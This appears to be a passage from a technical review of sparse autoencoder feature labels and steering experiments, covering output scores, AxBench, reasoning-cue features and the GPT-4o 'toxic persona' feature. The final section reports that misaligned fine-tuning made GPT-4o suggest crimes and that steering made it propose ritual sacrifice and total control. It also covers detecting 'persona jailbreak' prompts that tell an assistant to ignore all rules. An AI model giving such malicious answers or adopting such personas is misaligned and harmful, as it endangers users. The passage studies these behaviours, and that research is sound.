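This explanation makes the result look less like a failure. If the feature records that the model has just read "primary", forcing it on should make the model produce whatever usually comes next, and "school" is a good candidate. The label "the word 'primary'" correctly described the activations, and it also predicts the effect of steering once we take into account that a language model predicts the next word. Someone who labelled the feature from the steered text alone would probably have written "schools" or "education",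 which might have been wrong for texts on primary elections or primary colours.

A failed steer therefore refutes only the effect claim, not the activation claim. Here it refutes only the crude version of the effect claim, in which the feature makes the model write the feature's label. The same goes for Anthropic's immigration feature, which barely changed answers about immigration.

The "hair" feature has the reverse problem. Steering confirms that the feature pushes "hair" into the output, as its list of promoted tokens predicts. It doesn't confirm a label written from the texts that activate the feature, because none of the tokens that activate it most strongly is on that list. Those tokens could be unrelated to hair, or they could be words such as "blonde" or "brushed her", which make "hair" a likely next word, and then both labels would concern hair. An input score of 0 doesn't distinguish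 these cases because it counts only exact token matches.

### Why few features do both

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 features in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Most features had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both.

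This split arises partly because text rarely repeats a word immediately. A feature with two high scores would fire on a word and then make the model write the same word again, which would rarely be useful. The few features that do have two high scores mostly avoid this repetition because their lists include words that often follow the main word. The list for a "contact" feature in layer 18 also contains "lenses", and steering with the feature filled a sentence with "lenses". A "mission" feature produced "statement", and an "entered" feature produced "into". These features resemble the "primary" feature, except that the follow-on word is on the list.

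The rarity of features that score high on both the input and output sides is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that features mean different things on the two sides. It shows that the tokens differ, but determining whether the concepts also differ requires comparing descriptions of the two sides.

### Filtering features by output score

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score identifies good steering features. They first counted how many listed words appeared in 20-token continuations of 50 neutral openings. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain. Selecting only later-layer features raised the average to about 0.8, so depth alone does not explain the gain from selecting by output score.

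Next they ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B and dropped the features below various thresholds. The table also includes results that Wu and colleagues reported.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, original AxBench run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
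| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original run | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original run | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original run | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe holds only in comparison with the original run. In their own run, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. At layer 31, most of the increase from the original run's 0.140 to 0.470 was present before any filtering.

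They suggest that the higher unfiltered scores come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their run and an OpenAI model in the original. The order of averaging may matter as much. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe the benchmark, it combines the three ratings for each reply and then averages over replies. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the replies first and then combined the averages, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one reply gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each reply has an overall score of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. Steered models often produce this mixture because they tend either to answer the question or to talk about the concept.

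The comparison with other methods also needs care, because the filtered scores cover only the concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover the full set. Arad and colleagues also say that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that figure compares them with LoRA. SAEs reach 87% of ReFT-r1's performance and 51% of prompting's.

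Filtering probably helps, since the scores in their own run rise with the threshold at both layers, except for one dip at layer 20. The gain at layer 31 is modest, though, and prompting still scores much higher.

### Is the output score circular?

The output score compares the effect of steering with a feature to a list of words computed from that feature's direction, $d_i$. The calculation uses neither the feature's label nor any text that activates the feature. A high score shows that steering the model along $d_i$ produces the words on that list.

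Near the end of the model, steering is almost guaranteed to raise the words that the logit lens lists for a feature. After the last block, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, and these are the two steps of the logit lens, so a large enough push there would have to raise the listed words. This may explain much of the rise in output scores with depth. In earlier layers, a high score is informative because the later layers could have changed the direction's effect, as they did with "primary".

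The score also doesn't measure whether the tokens on the list are related in meaning. Every direction, including a random one, has 20 top tokens, and a strong push late in the model could raise them even if they had nothing in common. Arad and colleagues compared their filter with random subsets of features, but not with random directions. A person reading the list has to judge that "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" form a concept. The score shows only that the list predicts the effect.

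The experiment that counted listed words has the same weakness, because it uses the same list for selection and for scoring. The AxBench result avoids this problem because the judge checked the replies for concepts taken from public labels, which a language model wrote mostly from activating texts. The higher scores after filtering therefore suggest that labels written from activations predict the effect of steering better when a feature has a strong, predictable effect on the output. The evidence would be clearer if Arad and colleagues had reported the concept rating separately, since fluency and instruction-following also affect the overall score.

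### Better activation labels

Jørgensen and Hansen instead improved the results by writing better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They predicted that a post has a given tag if a feature fires on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They scored each feature-tag pair with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the feature fires on most posts with the tag and on few without it. After dropping rare tags, and features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs.

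Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench for several forums. It scored below prompting overall but nearly matched it on the concept rating alone. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The labels, which came entirely from activations, still predicted the effects well.

This seems to contradict the AxBench finding that the best detector of a concept steers no better than the labeled feature. Selection probably explains some of the difference, since Wu and colleagues needed one feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best 50 matches and ignore all other tags. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels are also subjects of whole posts, and a model can bring up baseball in almost any reply. It has fewer opportunities to produce something like "the second half of a hyphenated word". Their method didn't work well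 on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, so it may depend on the model or the dictionary.

Some failures are informative too. With a feature labeled "equipment", the model answered a question about eco-friendly holidays with advice on shoes, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a feature labeled "cavalry", it explained that "The chicken is ready to eat" could mean a hungry horse. Both outputs are close to the label but don't match it. Perhaps the first feature responds to footwear, which people may often discuss under the tag "equipment", and the second to horses. Steering can suggest a better label in this way, but someone would have to check it against the activating texts.

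### Labels written from outputs

Researchers had questioned labels based on activations well before AxBench. In 2023, Huang and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with values from other inputs and found no sign that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions to the output. A description's published score also did not predict its accuracy on their stricter test of which inputs activate the neuron (the correlation was −0.1).

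A year later, Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of SAE features by the features' effects on the model's output. They cut each text at the first token that activates the feature, increased the feature's activation from that point on, and let the model continue. According to Arad and colleagues, these intervention scores had a weak negative correlation with scores based on activations, so features that were easier to describe from their inputs tended, if anything, to be slightly harder to describe from their effects.

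Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, based labels on how features affect the model's output. They had GPT-4o mini write each label from one of three kinds of evidence: the texts that activate the feature most, its logit lens tokens, or the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is clamped high on 32 random passages. They then tested each label in two ways.

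In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge saw the label and the three resulting sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

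Labels from activating texts generally did best on the input test, and the other two kinds did best on the output test. On the output test for the residual stream SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of labels from activating texts, 57% of labels from the logit lens and 55% of labels from clamping. The 49% matters most for the usual practice of checking a label by steering, because activating texts are the standard source of labels. These labels beat chance by about 16 points but still failed about half the time. The researchers call this test fairly noisy, so some of these failures are weak evidence against the labels.

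Output labels pass more often partly because they are written from the effects of clamping, and the test then repeats the steering with new prompts and longer texts. Passing shows that the effect generalises to other prompts, but not that the feature fires on the concept. Labels written from activating texts pass less often, but a pass is more informative because these labels were written without steering.

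Combining evidence about what activates a feature with evidence about what it promotes gave the best results on both tests in almost every case. One feature in the paper shows why. It activates on text about business and competition, and raising its activation promotes words about war. Both descriptions are accurate, but together they suggest the more specific meaning of trade wars and bidding wars.

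They compared the activation and logit lens labels of 100 Gemma 2 features whose labels had passed the tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that combined into a fuller meaning, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The labels of the other 13% had no clear relation. The two labels are therefore usually related, which fits the expectation that training ties a feature's decoder direction to the texts where it fires. However, the sample leaves out features with a label that failed the tests, and the labels of those features probably agree less often.

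In one study, output labels also helped find inputs that activate features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled features that had never fired on a large body of text, and used their output descriptions and promoted tokens to write candidate prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features. But the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation as a success, so this is weak evidence that the features respond specifically to the words they promote.

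### Steering vectors built from measured effects

If a feature's own direction is an unreliable way of producing its concept, we can look for a better direction. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this with a method called SAE-TS. They steered Gemma 2 2B, collected the text it wrote, and ran that text through the unsteered model and the SAE to see which features fired. Subtracting the average activations on ordinary generated text gave the effect of steering on every feature:

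$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of feature activations.

One feature fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write years and increased features for digits, the space before a number and the last digit of a year. The feature for months was not among the ten largest effects. Chalnev and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, but they found similar cases, such as a feature that fires on "say" and increases a feature for "hello". These cases are like "primary" and "school".

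They measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear model, $\hat{y} = vM + b$, that predicts the effects of any vector $v$. To target feature $j$, they then used

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The first term is the direction that should increase feature $j$ most. The second removes the direction associated with effects that steering tends to have regardless of the vector used. The researchers compared this vector with the feature's own decoder direction and with Contrastive Activation Addition on nine topics. GPT-4o mini rated the text for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings at the best steering strength.

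| Topic | Feature's own direction | Contrastive Activation Addition | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
| Wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| Praise | 0.265 | 0.133 | 0.284 |
| Average of all nine | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |

London is the most useful case for judging labels. Steering along the London feature's decoder direction didn't produce any mention of London, even at high strengths, so a researcher who checked the label this way would have rejected it. But Chalnev and colleagues built the SAE-TS vector to make the model write text on which the London feature fires, and the judge found that this text was about London. This steering experiment is good evidence that the feature activates on text about London, even though its decoder direction was a bad way to produce the concept.

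SAE-TS steers a model towards text that activates a feature, so it tests a different claim from ordinary steering, which uses the feature's own direction. If the SAE-TS text matches the label, the feature detects the concept, whereas a match under ordinary steering means the feature produces it.

### Selection scores and steering effects

People who want to control a model often look for features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, such as answering a question correctly. They might score features by this correlation and steer with the highest-scoring one. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined whether such scores predict the effect of changing a feature.

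Suppose that two numbers inside the model are always equal on ordinary text, and that the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, and a straight-line fit implies that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1. But if we change only the first number, the output doesn't change. Ordinary text can't reveal this because it never changes one number without the other.

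Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if steering moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary on the observed prompts, scores computed from those prompts don't constrain the size or sign of the steering effect. In their experiments, nearly all of the typical steering push lay outside the directions that the prompts covered.

They tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital and adding numbers. For each feature, they predicted in two ways how an intervention would change the log-probability of the right answer. The first prediction used a straight-line fit between the feature's activation and the answer's log-probability across prompts. The second used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small push along the feature's direction.

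For small pushes, the straight-line fit typically overestimated the effect more than a hundredfold, while the gradient was close to exact. When Guo and colleagues removed single features and the answer changed, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the straight-line fit in 17% to 35%. They counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The fit uses only the activation on the last token, so it predicts no effect for a feature that fires only on earlier ones. Some of its misses are therefore predictions of zero rather than of the wrong sign.

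In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature for the task barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations much less but raised the probability to 0.403. That feature was therefore slightly suppressing a correct answer, even though it was selected because it correlates with correct answers. Guo and colleagues found this example after the main analysis, using a rule designed to pick out a clear contrast, so it isn't typical.

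These scores measure a feature's association with a task, while a label describes the feature in words, but both are based on when the feature fires. If a researcher picks a feature because it activates on honest answers, and then finds that steering with it makes the model less honest, the researcher may still have read the activations correctly.

The gradient predicted the effect well when the push was about as large as the feature's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Anthropic often clamped features at around that level or higher, which is another reason not to infer from a strong clamp what a feature does on ordinary text.

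## "Reasoning" features that respond to words such as "wait"

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often interrupt themselves with something like "Wait, let me double-check" and go back over an earlier step. Several research groups have looked for the SAE features behind this behaviour and steered with them, and the output often changed as the labels predicted. But steering with a feature that responds only to the word "wait" could change the output in the same way.

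### Finding features by contrast or by keyword

One common way to find "reasoning" features is contrastive selection. Researchers run the model on texts that contain reasoning and on ordinary texts, then pick the features whose activations differ most between the two. Another way is to list words that people use when they reason and look for features that fire on these words or make the model more likely to produce them.

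Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used the keyword method. They noticed that reasoning models consistently use the vocabulary of human reasoning, and hypothesised that these words mark specific moments in the model's internal reasoning. Their measure, ReasonScore, picked out features associated with uncertainty, exploratory thinking and reflection. Other groups used contrastive selection and reported that steering with the selected features made the model reason longer and with more confidence. In May 2026, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* cited ReasonScore as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms".

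Both methods share a weakness. A chain of thought differs from ordinary text in vocabulary and style as well as reasoning, so a feature may stand out because of any of the three.

### Steering a model's reasoning strategy

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (January 2026), Fang, Wang and colleagues reported some of the best steering results. They tried to make two 8-billion-parameter models use one of five strategies on demand, such as backtracking or checking a result by a different method.

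They first used the logit lens to find features with at least two of a strategy's keywords among the ten tokens they promoted most, which left a few dozen candidates out of 65,536 features. They then steered with each candidate on 50 partly finished answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept the feature that worked best. The final test used 200 answers to newer AIME problems and 200 answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Three language models voted on whether the steered text showed the strategy more explicitly than the unsteered text. The table shows how often the vote favoured steering, averaged over strategies and models.

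| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the keywords' logits directly | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting a written instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Steering vector | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

These results support the effect claim well, because the features also worked on new problems and in new subjects. They don't test the activation claim. As with the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the labels come from the features' effects on the output and didn't require reading the texts that activate the features.

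The first row of the table seems to rule out that the features only make the model write the keywords. However, Fang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the last layer of each model. If this means the output of the final block, steering there does little more than make the tokens listed by the logit lens more likely. The method would then also be keyword boosting, with better-chosen words and weights than the researchers' own list. The feature could change the model's later reasoning only through the words it made the model write.

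Steering also corrected some wrong answers and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the labels, because accuracy can also rise when a model reflects less. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes "confidence" vectors that greatly reduced reflection and backtracking in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Combining three such vectors raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and reduced token use by 13.69%.

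### How a "wait" feature can look like a reflection feature

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "wait", and its decoder direction makes that word more likely. If we steer with the feature after the model writes "so the total is 42", the next word becomes "Wait". Each new word depends on the text already written, and in the chains of thought the model was trained on, "Wait" usually comes before a doubt about the previous step. So the model continues with "did I count the first case twice?" and goes back to check. To a reader, steering appears to have made the model reflect more.

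The feature supplied one word, and the model continued from it as it normally would. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe this confound and conclude that such a change in behaviour doesn't imply that the feature represents the reasoning process. They cite earlier work in which simple changes to the words a model writes substantially improved its benchmark scores.

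Raising the feature does cause more reflection, so the claim about its effect still holds despite this objection. But the labels "reflection" and "the word 'wait'" predict the same output, just as "Morocco" and "mor" did in the Llama experiment. A prompt like the one that exposed "mor" might not help here, because writing "wait" leads to reflection. A better test would be to stop the model from writing "wait" and similar words while steering. If the model still went back to check its work, the feature would be doing more than making it write those words.

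### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues looked at the activating texts instead. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
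- **Semantic invariance:** it keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words with the same logical content.

The researchers found candidate features by contrastive selection, comparing activations on reasoning texts with activations on ordinary texts. The reasoning texts were solutions to hard mathematics problems and general questions with written-out reasoning, and the ordinary texts came from a large collection of web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average on reasoning and its average on ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 3 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 4, then *d* is 0.75.

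The researchers took the 100 highest-ranked features as candidates. They repeated this across 22 configurations, covering six models and different layers, datasets and ranking measures. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average *d* was between 0.675 and 1.043, so they distinguished reasoning from ordinary text.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate feature fires most strongly. They inserted three of these into ordinary 64-token texts, at the start, at intervals or in place of other words. They also tried inserting short phrases, for a total of eight methods, and used the result from the method with the largest effect. If the feature's activation rose significantly, with an effect size (*d*) of at least 0.2, they classed the feature as at least weakly token-driven.

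In the main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates met this standard. The table gives the results for each model, along with the share with a *d* of at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect. Each range covers the layers and datasets tested with the main ranking measure.

| Model | Any token-driven effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
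| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

With two other ranking measures, the share for one layer of Gemma 3 4B rose to 95% and 96%. Contrastive selection therefore often picks features that respond to a few words, but the size of the response depends heavily on the model, and large effects were rare in Gemma 2.

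Even a large rise in activation doesn't mean that the words fully explain the feature. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues found an average activation of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after they inserted the words and 558 on reasoning text, which suggests that the words account for nearly all of the difference. But the medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were 26, 69 and 144. Judged by the medians, the words accounted for only about a third of the difference.

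A feature that represents a change of plan might also respond to a stray "wait" in a web page, because the word is evidence that the writer is about to reconsider and the model's only input is the text. The injection test shows that a feature is sensitive to the cue, but we also need to know whether it fires on reasoning without the cue.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues tested this on the features that the inserted words had not affected. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and some of its activating texts, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature if the guess was right, and paraphrases of the activating texts that should not activate it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum activation on the reasoning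 texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on first-person problem-solving, such as a passage that divides 17 candies between two children, but not on a paraphrase that did the same division without "I need" or "I should". It also fired on text about a person who needs to determine whether their car tyres are properly inflated. Another feature fired on text about the need to "break down the overall problem into smaller subproblems", but not on "I will split the big task into smaller bits".

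The researchers tested 248 features from the main configurations in this way and another 126 from the other runs. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The paraphrases are good evidence against broad labels such as "reasoning", because they keep the same logic but the feature stops activating. The texts that are supposed to contain no reasoning are less convincing. In one of them, a counterexample for the division feature, someone works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which is arguably reasoning. A label such as "a writer planning the next step in the first person" would fit both the mathematics and the bookshelf text. It is narrower than "reasoning" but broader than any list of words.

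The result of zero also depends on the procedure. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind for a feature, then gave the final verdict itself. The researchers didn't test an uncontroversial feature, such as one for a famous bridge, in the same way, so we don't know how many good labels would pass. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, fired only weakly on some related texts.

### Why sparsity can favour the cue

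Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the cue and not the reasoning. They model the activation vector on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text. The random vector $g$, which spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, stands for everything that changes from text to text, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. The dictionary is assumed to be perfect, with one feature for each direction, and the objective adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of activation, much as in SAE training. The code that minimizes this objective shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

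Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue has a coordinate of 1, and the code keeps 0.8 of it. If the rest spreads over 4 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.5, and the code keeps about half of the rest's energy (its squared length). With 100 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.1, and the code keeps about 1%. The theorem shows that the kept share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

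The conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning texts have nothing in common except the cue. If the model had a single direction for "I am revising my plan", whatever the wording, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. So the theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that the model represents in a scattered way, but it doesn't establish whether the model does so. Ma and colleagues call the value of the theory "motivational" and rely on the experiments for evidence.

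### A small steering study

They also ran a small steering study with the three top-ranked features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, moving the model's activations along each feature's decoder direction by twice the feature's maximum activation.

| Feature | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

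The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which doesn't fit a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores below that suggest the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because the steering was too strong. Ma and colleagues tried only one strength and published no measure of whether the steered text contained more reflection, so their study is weak evidence for or against the labels. They don't consider steering performance a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

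### Are cues part of reasoning?

One could argue that the criteria are too strict, because a model reasons by writing words, so a feature that helps it decide when to write "wait" may be part of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that language patterns and reasoning aren't opposites and that their tests don't rule out features that respond to a mixture of the two.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined the activations just before the word "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It used crosscoders, a variant of SAEs, to learn a single dictionary for the model and its base version. A small set of features raised or lowered the probability of "wait", and changing them led to different patterns of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. If these features only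 affected the probability of the word, we would expect the text after it to be much the same for all of them.

The word "wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the model's answer through the chain of thought and found that it jumps at a certain point. The model tends to use "wait" to explore an alternative before the jump and to restate or verify after it. A feature that fires on every "wait" would be a poor detector of backtracking, even in a model that always says "wait" when it backtracks.

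*ReflCtrl* (2025) found that a direction associated with reflection helps predict whether the model's answer to a school-level maths problem is correct, and does so better than a baseline that uses the final layer. This suggests that the direction carries information about the model's uncertainty, not just about a word. But it doesn't show that the model uses this information to trigger reflection. The direction also isn't an SAE feature.

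Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time and say that reasoning could be spread across many of them. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning relies on a few strongly active features closely tied to syntax, which fits the findings on cues. It also reports that reasoning depends on fragile coordination between features, which fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion. If reasoning does depend on groups of features, a search for one "backtracking" feature may fail even if the SAE contains all the relevant information, and steering with one member of a group would tell us little about the group.

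### Features learned from longer passages

The failure may also come from training SAEs on one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) presents an alternative, the Mean-Chunk SAE, which averages the model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reconstruct the average. In a passage of 128 tokens, whatever a single "wait" adds on its own token shrinks to 1/128 of its size, while anything present throughout the passage keeps its full strength.

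They trained this SAE and several others on the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and tested them on five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. For each kind, the researchers used 400 passages to choose the feature that best detected it and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's cutoff so that the feature fired on at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents.

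A language model wrote two further versions of the test passages, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that kept cue words but removed the reasoning. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait" but no backtracking.

With cue words removed, the Mean-Chunk feature fired on 66% of backtracking passages. The features from the two token-level SAEs fired on fewer than 5%, about as often as they could fire on ordinary documents. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs detected reasoning best overall. We would expect this pattern if the token-level features had learned the cues.

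The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the versions without reasoning had to contain the words that most strongly activated the token-level features, but there was no similar requirement for the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people who search for reasoning will often want examples without the usual words. The scoring method also affects the results. When they averaged the standard token-level SAE's activations over 128-token passages before applying the cutoff, its detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, and its rejection of passages with only the cue words rose by 24 points.

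Backtracking is also only one of five kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues average how often a detector catches reasoning without cues and how often it rejects cues without reasoning. On this measure, the token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of a related chunk-level design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning but correctly reject every passage that had only cues. The chunk-level features are better, but still far from reliable across all five kinds.

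The 66% figure shows that an SAE can learn a feature that at least partly follows backtracking across different wordings. This feature would probably not satisfy Ma and colleagues, since it missed a third of the passages and they reject a feature after a handful of counterexamples.

Wang and colleagues also steered with 1,000 features from each SAE and compared the outputs with labels written from the activating texts. Mean-Chunk had the highest average score. They don't give a separate result for the feature that detects backtracking without "wait", so we don't know whether it can also make a model backtrack without writing the word.

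## The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

Most of the "reasoning" labels rested on one kind of evidence, such as the words a feature promotes or the texts that activate it. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used several kinds of evidence, including steering, to label a GPT-4o feature the "toxic persona" in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

Researchers found the feature while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

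### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and maths. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on correct answers. They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5.

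Their SAE has 2.1 million features. They trained it on the middle layer of the base model, which is GPT-4o before its training as a chat assistant, and applied the same SAE to every later version. For each feature, they computed the change in its average activation on the 44 questions:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and ranked the features by the average. A feature's number is its rank, so the toxic persona feature, #10, had the tenth-largest average rise in activation.

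Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector. For each of the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten strongest features, of which #10 had the largest effect. None of the nine features whose activation rose more than #10's is among these ten, so a large rise in activation doesn't imply a large effect on behaviour.

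Wang and colleagues reversed the usual order by steering first and interpreting only the features that had made GPT-4o malicious. As with the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the steered output therefore isn't a fresh test of the label. The texts that activate a feature do provide one, because a feature could have passed the selection without firing on anything malicious. For instance, one of the ten selected features fires on reflective first-person prose.

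### What activates the feature

On web text, feature #10 fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people. One of the top passages is a transcript of two German airmen laughing about their raids in the Second World War, and another is a news report about a prize for sexist remarks. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a post about the same work, gives another example, a Harry Potter story in which a character plots to force the hero into marriage.

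The feature's strongest activations often aren't on the words that reveal the speaker's character. The feature tends to stay active over long stretches of a document, so it is harder to dismiss as a detector of a few cue words, which many "reasoning" features seem to be.

In chat conversations, the feature fires most strongly on offensive passages and jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They used another model, o3-mini, to judge which prompts told the assistant to adopt a transgressive character, such as one that ignores all rules. The feature's highest activation on a prompt separated these "persona jailbreaks" from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

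This is good evidence for the activation claim because it tests the feature on thousands of prompts, not just its top examples. One weakness is that detailed character descriptions make prompts longer, which gives the feature more tokens on which it could reach a high peak. Wang and colleagues don't describe an adjustment for length.

### Steering up and down

With feature #10 turned up, the original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. Asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on power over others, with ritual sacrifice. Given one wish, it chose unlimited control over everyone's lives. These answers support the claim that turning up the feature has this effect.

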